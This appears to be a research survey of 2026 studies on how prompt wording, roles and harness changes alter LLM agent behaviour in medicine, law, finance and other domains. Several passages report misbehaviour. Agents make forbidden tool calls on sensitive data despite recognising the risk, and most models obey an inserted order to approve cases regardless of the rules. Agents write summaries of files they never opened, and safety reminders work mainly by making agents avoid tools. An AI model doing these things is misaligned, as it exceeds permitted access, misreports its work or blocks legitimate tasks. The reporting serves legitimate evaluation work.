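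The two success rates were nearly equal, but they measure only the finished code, not the work that produced it. The agents typically considered three or four extra approaches, implemented one and discarded the rest. They made no more changes to the code than before, so most of the extra work was in their reasoning. Runs with one discarded approach cost about 1.9 times as much as runs with none, but the median number of tool calls rose only from seven to eight.

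An instruction to be certain beyond any doubt also led the agents to make a median of 1.75 more tool calls after the visible tests had passed, and one agent reran a passing set of tests six times. Each extra result makes the requests that follow longer. Across all the instructions, runs with the most redundant checking cost about 18 times as much as runs with none and were no more successful.

The harness affected how far such behaviour could spread. An instruction to read the whole project before editing multiplied the amount of reasoning by 4 to 4.8 in Claude Code, but only by 1.1 to 2.4 in Pi, a harness with a much shorter system prompt and fewer tools.

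The direction of these effects was easier to predict than their size. Weinberger and Hozez wrote four versions of the request for several approaches and tested them on three models. All four versions increased reasoning in every model, by an average factor that ranged from 3.0 for a concise version to 6.7 for a wordy one. Repeating the task's requirements in other words had almost no effect, so length itself wasn't the cause.

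The instruction to work efficiently looked harmless on these well-specified tasks. A later experiment included an ambiguous task whose missing details were in a requirements file elsewhere in the project. Three of five runs with the efficiency instruction failed the hidden tests, compared with none of five without it. In the failed runs, the agent hadn't opened the requirements file. The visible tests passed, so it received no error that might have made it look further. Five runs per prompt are too few to estimate the size of the harm.

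### An edit that mattered mainly in longer conversations

In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) revised the system prompt used with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that scores whether a model makes the right tool calls, either for one request or over a conversation with several. They told the model to stop when it had completed the request, check each tool's requirements, break complex requests into steps, and use error messages to correct failed calls.

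With the new prompt, the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 22.7 to 37.2 on conversations but only from 83.9 to 84.8 on single requests. A developer who tested only single requests would have concluded that the new prompt made almost no difference.

Compounding can't easily explain the larger gain. After about 8.4 steps, a success rate of 83.9% per step would fall to 22.7%, while 84.8% per step would fall to about 24.8%, a difference of only two points. This comparison is rough because the steps in a conversation differ from single requests, but it suggests that the new prompt affected behaviour that matters mainly in longer tasks, such as using earlier results and knowing when to stop.

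Liu and colleagues also repeated the original prompt's text to test whether added length alone would raise the score. The repeated version scored 23.6, compared with 22.9 for the original in the same test. A version with only the instructions about stopping and checking requirements scored 36.0, close to the full revision's 37.5. Each score comes from one run of the benchmark, and chance can shift a score by up to about 3 points, so the difference between 36.0 and 37.5 could be due to chance. The revised prompt also required a different format for tool calls, which may account for part of the gain.

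Another of their experiments shows that earlier reasoning affects later steps. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored about 3 to 5 points higher when the harness kept the model's past reasoning in the conversation than when it removed it.

### Tools and sensitivity to wording

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* that tools often made agents more sensitive to wording, even though a tool such as a calculator returns the same result however the user phrases the question. They tested six open models on questions about molecules, graphs, music, financial tables and mathematics, using five wordings of the instructions for each subject.

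One question was how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) a molecule has, and Qwen3-8B could call a tool to count them. With four of the five wordings, it called the tool and answered correctly. With the fifth, it tried to count the atoms itself, ran out of space and gave a wrong answer. When the researchers put the tool's result directly in the prompt, the model answered correctly with all five.

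The wording had changed whether the model used the tool. Accuracy depends on that decision as follows:

accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)

Here *c* is the share of runs with at least one tool call, *a₁* is the accuracy of those runs and *a₀* is the accuracy of the others. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when it calls a tool and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If a rewording reduces the share of runs with a call from 90% to 60%, accuracy falls from about 93% to 79%, and the drop would be larger if the tool improved accuracy more.

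Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much the difference in accuracy between two models varied across the wordings. If one model leads by 10 points with one wording and trails by 7 with another, the spread is 17 points. For molecules, the median spread was 17 points when models decided for themselves whether to call a tool, and 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's result. Tools still made the models 23 to 56 points more accurate on molecules than answering directly.

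An instruction about the form of the answer could stop a model from using its tools. When the prompt asked for only the letter of the chosen option, Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of runs, compared with at least 61% with the other wordings. The instruction was meant to shorten the answer, but the model also skipped the tool call that would have made the answer correct. Removing the instruction made the model call a tool with every wording, though the same change had much less effect on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4.

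Changes to the harness reduced the problem in some subjects. Three models used their built-in tool-calling format instead of writing calls as ordinary text. On molecule tasks, all three then called a tool in every run, whatever the prompt wording, and the extra sensitivity disappeared. But in mathematics, where a tool's result is only one part of the solution, Qwen3-8B's rate of tool use still ranged from 24% to 84% across prompt wordings.

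These experiments varied the instructions around a question, not a developer's system prompt, and measured comparisons between models. Still, the results suggest that a single wording is unlikely to work for every model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ranked the five wordings by how often each led to a tool call, and the rankings barely agreed across the six models.

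## The same edit compared across domains

Two agents with the same model and standing instructions can still receive different requests, use different tools and work for people who judge results differently. The same edit to their instructions can therefore change one agent's behaviour more than the other's, or change both equally but improve only one agent's work.

### Why an effect may differ

An agent's starting rate limits how much an edit can raise it. If the clinic's agent already asks about new symptoms in 98% of runs, a reminder to ask can add at most two percentage points. The same reminder could add up to 40 points for an agent that asks in 60% of runs. Rates near 100% are hard to move even within that limit, because a change in the model's scores has the most effect when two options are about equally likely. One way to allow for the starting rate is to measure how much of the gap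 to 100% an edit closes. A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap, and so does a rise from 90% to 95%.

An edit can also have less effect in a domain where the wording of requests already encourages the behavior the edit is meant to produce. Requests to a legal agent often contain words such as "privileged" and "confidential", which may make a model cautious before the developer adds any warning. A reminder about privacy would then change the legal agent's behavior less than it would change that of an agent that receives requests about server settings.

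Tools matter because many instructions are about actions. "Check the facts before you answer" can send an agent with a search tool to look something up, but an agent without one can only reread its draft or write that it has checked. To isolate the effect of the wording, a study must keep each agent's tools the same before and after the edit. Similarly, when Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) compared models they had retrained for legal, tax and news work with other models in *Thomson*, they gave every model identical prompts, and the same tools wherever a test allowed any. The results suggest that retraining also has uneven effects. The larger Thomson model scored 85.7 on a test of legal agents, up from 70.6 for the open model it was retrained from, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

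Finally, domains differ in what counts as a good answer. A patient who asks when to take a tablet may be happy with one sentence, while a client who asks whether a contract can end early also needs to know the exceptions. If adding "Be brief." to both agents' prompts cuts both answers to one sentence, their behaviour has changed in the same way, but a reviewer will score the medical answer higher and the legal answer lower.

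These causes usually occur together, so a difference between two domains doesn't by itself reveal which of them produced it.

### Three prompt endings in six domains

In *Mind the GAP* (February 2026), Cartagena and Teixeira tested the same edits in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each domain had its own system prompt, four or five simulated tools, and rules defining which tool calls were forbidden. They varied only the end of the system prompt. The neutral version added nothing. The second added a safety reminder telling the agent to verify that an action was authorised before calling a tool, to leave sensitive personal data alone unless it had explicit permission, and to explain any refusal. The third urged the agent to call the relevant tools first and to use all of them.

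In each domain, six models each received seven requests that invited forbidden calls and two legitimate requests for comparison. Every request had two phrasings and was run under three monitoring settings, with three repeats. This produced 17,420 usable records, 13,533 of them from the requests that invited forbidden calls. Fixed software rules identified the forbidden calls, so scoring did not depend on a language model's judgement. An attempt counted even when the harness blocked it.

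The table gives the percentage of those 13,533 runs in which the agent attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Urged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

The safety reminder raised every model's rate, by 15 points for Claude and 42 for GPT-5.2. Cartagena and Teixeira think Claude's range was narrower because its training made its behaviour less dependent on the prompt. Claude also started with a high rate, so the reminder could raise it by at most 20 points. Urging the agent to use tools lowered the rate for five models, as expected, but raised DeepSeek's from 21% to 50%.

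### How urging DeepSeek to use tools made it safer

An agent that calls no tools cannot make a forbidden call. The rates in the table therefore combine two quantities:

share without a forbidden call = z + (1 − z) × s

Here *z* is the share of runs in which the agent calls no tools, and *s* is the share of the remaining runs in which it avoids forbidden calls.

With the neutral prompt, DeepSeek called no tool in 7% of runs and avoided forbidden calls in 14% of the rest. The formula gives 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.14, or about 20%, which matches the measured 21% apart from rounding. When the prompt urged it to use tools, DeepSeek called none in 35% of runs and avoided forbidden calls in 22% of the rest, which gives about 49%. If the rate among tool-using runs had stayed at 14%, the total would have been 44%, so roughly 24 of the 29 points came from the increase in runs without tool calls. DeepSeek's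 average number of calls per run fell from 3.4 to 1.8.

The instruction had the opposite effect to what its wording called for, and the cause is unknown. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest a quirk of DeepSeek's training or a conflict between its safety training and the encouragement to use tools, but they tested neither explanation. DeepSeek's rate rose across domains, from 23 points in law to 34 points in education, so testing it in more domains would not have revealed that the other models respond differently.

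The safety reminder also worked mainly by stopping tool use. With the reminder, GPT-5.2 made no tool calls in 67% of runs, up from 22%. Among the runs where it did call a tool, the share that avoided forbidden calls rose only from 11% to 15%. Much of Claude's lead with the neutral prompt came from the 74% of runs in which it called no tools. When it did call a tool, it avoided forbidden ones in 24% of runs, compared with 11% to 15% for the other models.

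Making no call is a good response to a request for data the agent must not touch. But an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on this measure. On the legitimate requests, the models attempted forbidden calls in 1.8% of runs with the neutral prompt, 1.9% with the reminder and 7.7% when the prompt urged them to use tools. These rates don't show how often the agents did the work, so a company that added the reminder would need to measure that separately.

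### The reminder's effect in each domain

Cartagena and Teixeira report the rates for every combination of model, domain and ending. The safety reminder's effect, in percentage points, is the rate with the reminder minus the neutral rate.

| Model | Pharma-ceuticals | Finance | Education | Employment | Law | Infra-structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +10 | +20 | +31 | +2 | +4 | +26 |
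| GPT-5.2 | +56 | +59 | +41 | +35 | +21 | +40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +56 | +9 | +27 | +21 | +14 | +18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +29 | +10 | +17 | +29 | +10 | +8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +59 | +43 | +39 | +22 | +17 | +22 |
| GLM-4.7 | +52 | +39 | +33 | +27 | +29 | +37 |

All 36 effects are positive, so their direction was easy to predict, but their size was not. The reminder had nearly equal effects on GPT-5.2 in pharmaceuticals and finance, but its effect on Grok was 56 points in pharmaceuticals and only 9 in finance.

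Some of the effects are small because the starting rate was already high. With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 98% of employment runs, so it could gain at most two points, and it gained both. Starting rates do not explain the smaller effects in law. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 16% to 72% in pharmaceuticals, closing 67% of the gap to 100%. In law it rose from 44% to 65%, closing only 38% of the gap.

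Legal vocabulary may be part of the reason. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that talk of privilege and confidentiality leads a model to refuse in words but does not stop its tool calls. With the safety reminder in the prompt, the six models attempted a forbidden call and then refused in their final message in 219 runs, 108 of them in law. A keyword search classified 99% of all forbidden legal runs as cases in which the agent recognised a risk and went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this result is weak evidence because the keywords overlap with ordinary legal terms.

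The gaps between domains also reflect differences in the tests. The rules in pharmaceuticals and infrastructure took account of what data the agent had asked for, while those in the other four domains forbade any call to a tool that opened sensitive data. Each rate comes from about 126 runs, so chance could shift an effect by up to about 12 points either way. The 35-point gap between GPT-5.2's effects in pharmaceuticals and law is too large to be explained by ordinary variation between runs. But the runs repeat only seven requests, and seven requests to one imaginary law firm may be a poor guide to legal work in general.

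Urging the agents to use tools also had uneven effects. Excluding DeepSeek, it lowered the rate in 29 of 30 combinations of model and domain. The exception was Claude in infrastructure, where the rate rose by 3 points, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.2's rate fell by 35 points in infrastructure but by only 4 in education, where it started at 12% and had little room to fall.

In Cartagena and Teixeira's results, the ranking of the domains by difficulty differs between models, although they write that no model reverses it. With the neutral prompt, infrastructure was Claude's worst domain, at 49%, but GPT-5.2 did better there (38%) than in finance (26%) or pharmaceuticals (16%). DeepSeek did better in law than in employment, while Claude did better in employment. Employment and law did have the two highest rates for all six models. Still, a company could not use one model's ranking to decide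 which domains need the most testing with another model.

In one comparison, the effect changed direction between domains. The researchers phrased each request in two ways, either naming the tool or data to use or describing only the goal. Naming the tool or data increased GPT-5.2's forbidden calls by 21 to 29 points in pharmaceuticals, finance and infrastructure, but reduced them by 19 points in employment. The researchers had not planned this breakdown by domain as a main test, so the result is exploratory. It also comes from only a few dozen runs for each phrasing, and the other five models showed no significant overall effect. The phrasing was also part of the user's request, which a developer does not control.

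### Expert roles in six domains

Many developers begin a system prompt with an expert role, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist." In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such roles on 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. They wrote 38 role prompts, from addiction counsellor to corporate lawyer. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answered every question under four conditions: with no role, with a general expert role, with the role whose text most resembled the question, and with a role that another model picked from a shortlist of similar ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced them.

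The roles made almost no difference to the overall score. Answers without a role averaged 4.390, and answers with a role picked from the shortlist averaged 4.382. But the picked role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Safety rose by 0.12, and the other three scores changed by 0.05 or less.

With the picked role, the average score rose from 4.394 to 4.457 in medicine and from 4.389 to 4.445 in psychology, but only the medical gain had strong statistical support. In finance, law, science and technology, answers without a role scored highest. The losses in those four domains were probably small too. The overall averages imply a mean loss of about 0.04, assuming every domain had the same number of questions.

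The type of question mattered more than these domain differences suggest. The picked role raised the average from 4.376 to 4.403 on the 850 questions that asked for advice, but lowered it from 4.435 to 4.319 on the 284 that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. Xiao and colleagues suggest that medicine and psychology benefited because people who ask for advice there value caution and structure, whereas an explanation needs plain language. If so, a role that helps a medical agent answer questions about chest pain might hurt one that mostly explains how vaccines work. Comparing the same type of question within each domain would test this directly.

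The roles also differed between domains, so the comparison was between edits of the same kind, not identical sentences. Better-written medical roles could have produced the same pattern. A judge that favours professional language could have inflated the scores for depth, and Xiao and colleagues warn that their results do not measure what people prefer. The result is most useful as an example of how the same edit can count as better or worse depending on the standard used. Depth rose and clarity fell, so whether a company would keep the role depends on which of the two it cares about more.

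### Edits made by prompt optimisers

A prompt optimiser is a program that tries to improve a prompt by repeatedly editing it and testing the edited versions on sample tasks. Its logs contain thousands of edits, with a score before and after each one. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) used such logs to look for kinds of edit that accompany gains in some types of task and losses in others.

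Gong and Wen's main analysis covered 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from one optimiser, DSPy, and five types of task: common sense, mathematics, logic, following a sequence of operations, and combining several facts. GPT-4o rated the prompts on features such as clarity, irrelevant material and encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning. For each feature, Gong and Wen compared how accuracy changed after edits that increased that feature with how it changed after other edits. They weighted the data to adjust for differences in the earlier prompt of each pair, such as length.

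Twelve features and five types of task gave 60 possible associations. Eleven were statistically significant by the usual test, compared with about three expected by chance if none were real. Only two remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, both in sequence tasks. Adding irrelevant or redundant material was associated with a 6.0-point drop, and encouraging self-monitoring with a 6.2-point gain. In common-sense tasks, adding irrelevant or redundant material was associated with a 3.2-point gain, which would mean its effect depends on the task, but that association was not significant after the correction.

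Two more associations appeared in a separate search for particular phrases in the text the optimiser had inserted. Reminders such as "make sure to" were associated with a fall of 10.3 points in mathematics. Phrases such as "concisely", "briefly" or "avoid" were associated with a fall of 8.3 points in logic, but with changes of about a point or less in every other type of task. Gong and Wen suggest that an instruction to be brief may cut short the written reasoning that logic problems need.

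These associations do not show that the edits caused the changes. An optimiser may add a reminder because the previous prompt was failing, and it often makes several edits at once. The mathematics tasks also began with an average accuracy of 97%, so their scores could fall much further than they could rise. Most of the decline in mathematics came from one of the two problem sets, where the unadjusted difference was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 points in the other.

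Gong and Wen also checked their result without relying on GPT-4o's ratings, using word count as a stand-in for irrelevant material. In sequence tasks, longer prompts went with a gain of 9.7 points, which is the opposite of the result they were checking, but they present the two as agreeing. They also describe the sequence group as two sets of problems in one passage and as a single set in another. Their logs offer some support for the idea that the task changes an edit's effect, but they are a poor basis for advice about which phrases to use for which tasks.

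### Cases in which the domain made little difference

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) placed agents in simulated offices for city budgeting, hospital planning, education and environmental monitoring. Each office was a folder of records, and the agent could read files, write new ones and run code. Ten models completed 2,400 runs with four system prompts. Three prompts were open-ended, such as "Do what you want", and the fourth asked for a short file summarising the folder's contents.

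The researchers sorted each run with the open-ended prompts by what the agent left behind, such as nothing, generic filler, or a file that agreed with the records. The share of runs with each outcome differed by at most three percentage points across the four offices. The share in which the agent produced a file or set itself a task ranged from 17.6% in healthcare to 20.4% in environmental monitoring, but from 0% to 90% across models.

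Asking for the summary raised the share of runs that produced something from 18.7% to 86.0%. City budgeting reached 91.3%, the highest of the four domains, and the other three averaged about 84%. The same request reduced the share of runs in which agents read the records from 96.9% to 50.0%, so many agents summarized files they had not opened. An instruction that names a task can evidently have a large effect in several domains at once.

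The close agreement under the open-ended prompts is weak evidence that the domains respond alike, because in 80% of those runs the agent wrote nothing before it ran out of turns or time, which left little room for the domains to differ. Averages over ten models can also hide opposite shifts. When Kozachek and Srivastava compared the offices with an almost empty folder, agents overall produced something in 18.7% of runs in the offices and 16.0% in the folder. But Claude Sonnet 4's share was 21.6 percentage points higher in the offices, while Llama 3.1 8B's was 15.4 points lower.

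They also reworded two of the open-ended prompts and tested the new versions on two small models, with ten runs for each combination of model, wording and office. The table shows the percentage of runs that produced something for two pairs of wordings, where both wordings in a pair were meant to mean the same thing.

| Model | Wording | Budgeting | Healthcare | Education | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
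| Llama 3.1 8B | "No task has been assigned to you." | 50 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "There is currently no task for you to complete." | 90 | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | "Do whatever you would like to do." | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | "It is entirely up to you what you do." | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Llama produced more with the second wording in all four offices. Qwen's rate changed sharply in education and hardly at all elsewhere. In education, Qwen also wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original "Do what you want.", in none with one rewording and in all with the other. The wording affected what each model wrote less than how often it wrote, since Llama's files were generic with every wording and none of Qwen's were.

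With ten runs per cell, a different outcome in two or three runs changes a rate by 20 or 30 points. Llama's rate also went from 53% to 100% when the researchers repeated the budgeting runs with the original prompt, so some of the variation in the table probably isn't caused by the wording.

Agents that apply explicit rules seem to be much steadier. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models nine cases to decide: three grade appeals, three loan applications and three emergency patients. The prompt stated the rules, such as a minimum credit score of 680, and the facts that settled the case. The researchers added either an emotional story or a neutral passage of similar length, neither of which should have affected the decision.

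The emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.5 points in education, +0.3 in finance and −0.8 in medicine, and none of these shifts was distinguishable from zero. When a relevant fact changed, the models responded correctly in 82.2% of checks, so they were not simply repeating one answer. Most of the failures came from two education cases that depended on whether the documentation was good enough, which is less clear-cut than whether a score exceeds 680.

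The stories were part of the case material, so those figures do not measure the effect of a prompt edit. Chun and Elkins came closer to measuring that in a further test, where they removed the instruction to ignore irrelevant stories and the labels that marked the stories as inadmissible. The effect of the stories remained negligible, even though the instruction had looked like a necessary safeguard. With only three cases in each domain, Chun and Elkins could have missed a difference that appears in other kinds of decision.

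The models were less steady when instructions changed the decision itself. When the researchers inserted a direct order to approve the case regardless of the rules, seven of the eight models followed it.

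## What wording does within medicine and within law

Medicine and law each cover many kinds of work, so a prompt edit can help with one task and harm another in the same field. Many emergency patients need urgent treatment, but few of a family doctor's patients do. A lawyer who reviews a contract tries to find every problem in it, while one who advises a client must also avoid promising too much.

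Some studies in medicine and law change the operator's instructions, for example by giving the model a role. Others reword the question or add details to the patient's account. Only the first kind of change is a prompt edit, but most of the evidence comes from the other two.

### Rewording medical questions

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with extra medical training answer more consistently than general models when a question is reworded, as they might if they treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same thing. The test used 200 multiple-choice questions from two collections, one based on the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o mini reworded each question in ten ways, such as spelling out abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or reframing what the question asks.

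It is hard to check automatically that a rewording keeps the meaning. Common similarity measures can give a high score to "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain", which mean opposite things. Alkaeed and colleagues instead used three models that judge whether one text implies another. A rewording passed if at least two of the three found that it and the original implied each other. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed the rewordings, and 1,761 of the 2,000 remained.

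For each question, the researchers calculated:

sensitivity = rewordings that change the model's answer / all accepted rewordings

The researchers tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine of which had extra medical training. Average sensitivity ranged from 7% to 17%. On 15% to 37% of questions, a model was right with some wordings and wrong with others. The researchers always took the option with the highest probability, so random variation between runs did not affect the results.

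Medical training did not reliably make the models less sensitive to wording. On DiagnosisQA, the other collection, seven medical models were between 2.2 points less sensitive and 2.7 points more sensitive than general models of the same family and size, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. On the exam questions, the biomedical version of Qwen3-8B answered 72% correctly, compared with 56% for the general version. But whether it answered correctly depended on the wording for 37% of questions, compared with 32% for the general version.

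A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest figure on the exam questions, at 15%, but it answered only 29% of them correctly. Random guessing among five options would get 20%.

Reframing the question was among the most disruptive changes, and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones also changed many answers on the exam questions. Spelling out abbreviations or switching between active and passive sentences mattered less. The effect of everyday terms matters for the clinic's appointment agent, because its patients rarely write in clinical terms. The figures may overstate the problem for larger systems, because the researchers ran the models in a compressed form. Without compression, Llama 3.1 8B's sensitivity on DiagnosisQA was 3% instead of 7%.

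Alkaeed (2026) warns in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* that rewording can lead to dangerous advice, but the measured changes are small. On 100 questions, GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% when synonyms replaced medical terms, and to 94.2% when the sentence structure changed. Changing the structure lowered the rate for BioBERT, an older model trained on biomedical text, from 98.1% to 93.4%. The conclusion calls a drop of about this size a loss of accuracy, but the figures match the rate of valid responses, which the paper defines only loosely. Some replacements may also have changed the meaning. One example replaces "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope".

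Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions did not detectably change accuracy, but 8% to 23% of the answers changed. Suppose a system diagnoses 100 patients from tissue images, and a rewording turns ten correct diagnoses into errors and ten errors into correct diagnoses. Its accuracy stays the same, but ten patients now have a wrong diagnosis that the old wording would have avoided.

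### Changing the patient's account

Larger models can be very consistent when only the wording changes. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (Subedi, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o on 52 clinical scenarios, and both models returned the same diagnosis for every equivalent version of a scenario. With only 52 scenarios, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 6%.

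Subedi then added plausible but irrelevant details to the patient's account and left the clinical evidence unchanged. Gemini changed its diagnosis in 40% of cases and ChatGPT in 30%. By contrast, Chun and Elkins found that emotional stories had almost no effect on decisions about emergency patients when the prompt stated explicit rules. The results may differ because a diagnosis usually requires the model to decide for itself which details matter, but the two studies also used different models and different kinds of detail.

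The perfect consistency Subedi reported may also depend on what the test measured, since Li and colleagues found that models' lists of diagnoses changed. A model can keep the same diagnosis at the top of its list while changing the alternatives below it, and a doctor may use those alternatives to decide which tests to order.

### Medical roles

*The Persona Paradox* (2026) tested how adding a medical role to a prompt, such as "You are an emergency physician", affects performance on clinical tasks from emergency and primary care. In emergency scenarios, the roles of emergency doctor and emergency nurse consistently improved performance compared with no role or the role of a helpful assistant. In primary care, the same medical roles often reduced accuracy, by about 10 percentage points. The answers of some smaller models also became about 20 points less consistent, and the models' confidence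 became a worse guide to whether they were right.

One possible reason is that an emergency role makes a model readier to treat a case as urgent. Suppose that, without the role, a model recognises 80% of urgent cases and wrongly labels 10% of the others as urgent. With the role, it recognises 95% of urgent cases but wrongly labels 25% of the others. In this invented example, the role changes the model's behaviour in the same way in both settings:

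| Setting | Urgent cases per 100 patients | Correct without the role | Correct with the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 60 | 84% | 87% |
| Primary care | 5 | 89.5% | 76% |

Accuracy rises in emergency care because most patients there are urgent cases. It falls in primary care because the extra false alarms far outnumber the extra urgent cases the model recognises. The small average gain that Xiao and colleagues found from expert roles in medicine could combine opposite effects like these.

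Other evidence on medical roles is less favourable. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) compared five prompt styles on three sets of clinical questions. It reports that asking the model to play a role lowered accuracy for all five models on all three sets, and recommends avoiding such prompts in healthcare. That recommendation is broader than the evidence, because the models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the ones companies use for demanding agents. The samples were also small, with 3,000 answers divided among 75 combinations of model, style and question set, or 40 per combination.

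*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* also tests changes that an operator could make. Varying only the sentence that framed the task changed a quarter of the answers from SlideChat, the steadiest of the four systems it tested. Adding a one-line persona changed Qwen3-VL's accuracy by more than chance could readily explain. All these tests of roles scored answers to set questions or scenarios, so they don't show how a role affects an agent that can search a patient's records or ask a follow-up question.

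### Instructions for biomedical agents

Evidence from agents is easier to find in drug research than in patient care. *Exploring Modularity of Agentic Systems for Drug Discovery* (van Weesep, Genheden and colleagues, 2025) varied the system prompt of a chemistry agent with 17 tools. The default prompt, which came with the agent software, contained examples with fictional tools. A "clean" version left out the irrelevant examples, and a "relevant" version added instructions and examples from computational chemistry.

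The agent answered 26 questions, such as how much a molecule weighs or how many nitrogen atoms it contains, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100. The default prompt had the highest average score on at least four questions and the lowest on at least three. The effect of changing the prompt also differed between models from the same family, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The change in ranking from question to question is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the three prompts were equally good, noise alone would rank the default first on about nine of the 26 questions and last on about another nine. Van Weesep and colleagues describe the comparison as an initial experiment, and larger differences on repeated runs would be stronger evidence. Still, the study gives developers little reason to assume that relevant examples will improve every answer, even within chemistry.

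The same agents also show that a change's effect on one question can be a poor guide to its effect on another. Van Weesep and colleagues compared agents that write code to use their tools with agents that call the tools one at a time, which is a difference in the harness, not the prompt. Agents that wrote code scored higher on average with each of the five models tested. They did much better at finding the weight of a molecule given in chemical notation, but worse at finding the weight of caffeine.

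In another biomedical agent, removing the role instructions made almost no difference. *SSE-Bio* (Meng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions by linking diseases, proteins, drugs and symptoms. A manager plans the work, a second agent carries it out, a critic checks it, and a smaller model decides what information to retrieve. The researchers replaced the system prompts of the first three with a generic sentence or removed them. The table shows scores, in percent, on questions with a single answer. Each test item pairs a question that needs one link with a related question that needs two.

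| System prompts | One-link question | Two-link question | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 20.7 | 16.1 |
| "You are a helpful biomedical assistant." | 46.7 | 21.0 | 16.3 |
| Specific to each role | 47.2 | 21.4 | 16.5 |

Removing the role prompts lowered the share of pairs with both answers correct by 0.44 percentage points, or at most about ten of the roughly 2,290 pairs in the test set. Stopping the system from retrieving any facts or saved procedures lowered the share much more, from 16.5% to 10.6%.

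These results don't mean that the agents needed no instructions. Meng and colleagues kept the user prompts, the required input and output formats, the saved procedures and the stopping rule, so the text the agents received still contained much of what they had to do. A developer whose system prompt contains the only description of the task could lose far more by deleting it.

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, found much larger effects of wording in a task that asked models to choose genes for further study. The models received a table of statistics and two versions of a request for the top 20 genes. Riasat measured the agreement between the two resulting lists as:

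overlap = genes on both lists / genes on either list

The overlap was 0.74 for GPT-5.2 (about 17 shared genes for two lists of 20), 0.08 for Gemini 3 (about 3) and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 (all 20). Random variation is unlikely to explain the differences, because each model gave nearly identical lists when Riasat repeated the same prompt.

The two versions of the request asked for slightly different things, since one emphasised statistical significance and the other emphasised effect size. Gemini's new list may therefore have been a reasonable response to the new emphasis. Claude's perfect overlap doesn't establish that it is reliable, because in a separate test it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. Each request was a single question with all the data supplied, so the study shows how wording can affect answers in biomedical research but not how it affects an agent's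 run.

### Rewording legal questions

US judges often interpret a word in a contract or statute as an ordinary speaker of English would. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the parties disputed whether "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the word's ordinary meaning and discussed their answers in his opinion.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether models answer questions of this kind dependably. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 invented insurance disputes. They reworded the question in nine ways without changing the facts or the policy. Some versions asked for "yes or no", "no or yes" or a choice between two lettered options. Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement such as "John is covered by the insurance",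 or with its negative.

Across 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 disputes, a model reached the same conclusion with all nine forms of the question in only nine. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce about eight. Adding "not" to the statement in the agreement question produced a 46-point change in the share of disputes that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 70B judged to be covered, even after the researchers accounted for "yes" meaning the opposite.

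Counting only the disputes where all nine forms led to the same conclusion understates the consistency of GPT-4, the strongest model. It reached the same conclusion with at least seven of the nine forms in 125 of the 138 disputes, far more often than random answers would. Four forms produced two-thirds of the conclusions that went against a model's majority, and three of those four used disagreement or a negative. People also find some of these forms confusing, especially a request to disagree with a negative statement. But even without those four, the remaining five forms all led a model to the same conclusion in only 33% of combinations, so awkward negatives explain only part of the inconsistency.

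Consistent answers did not guarantee a sensible reading here either. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes, regardless of what the policy covered.

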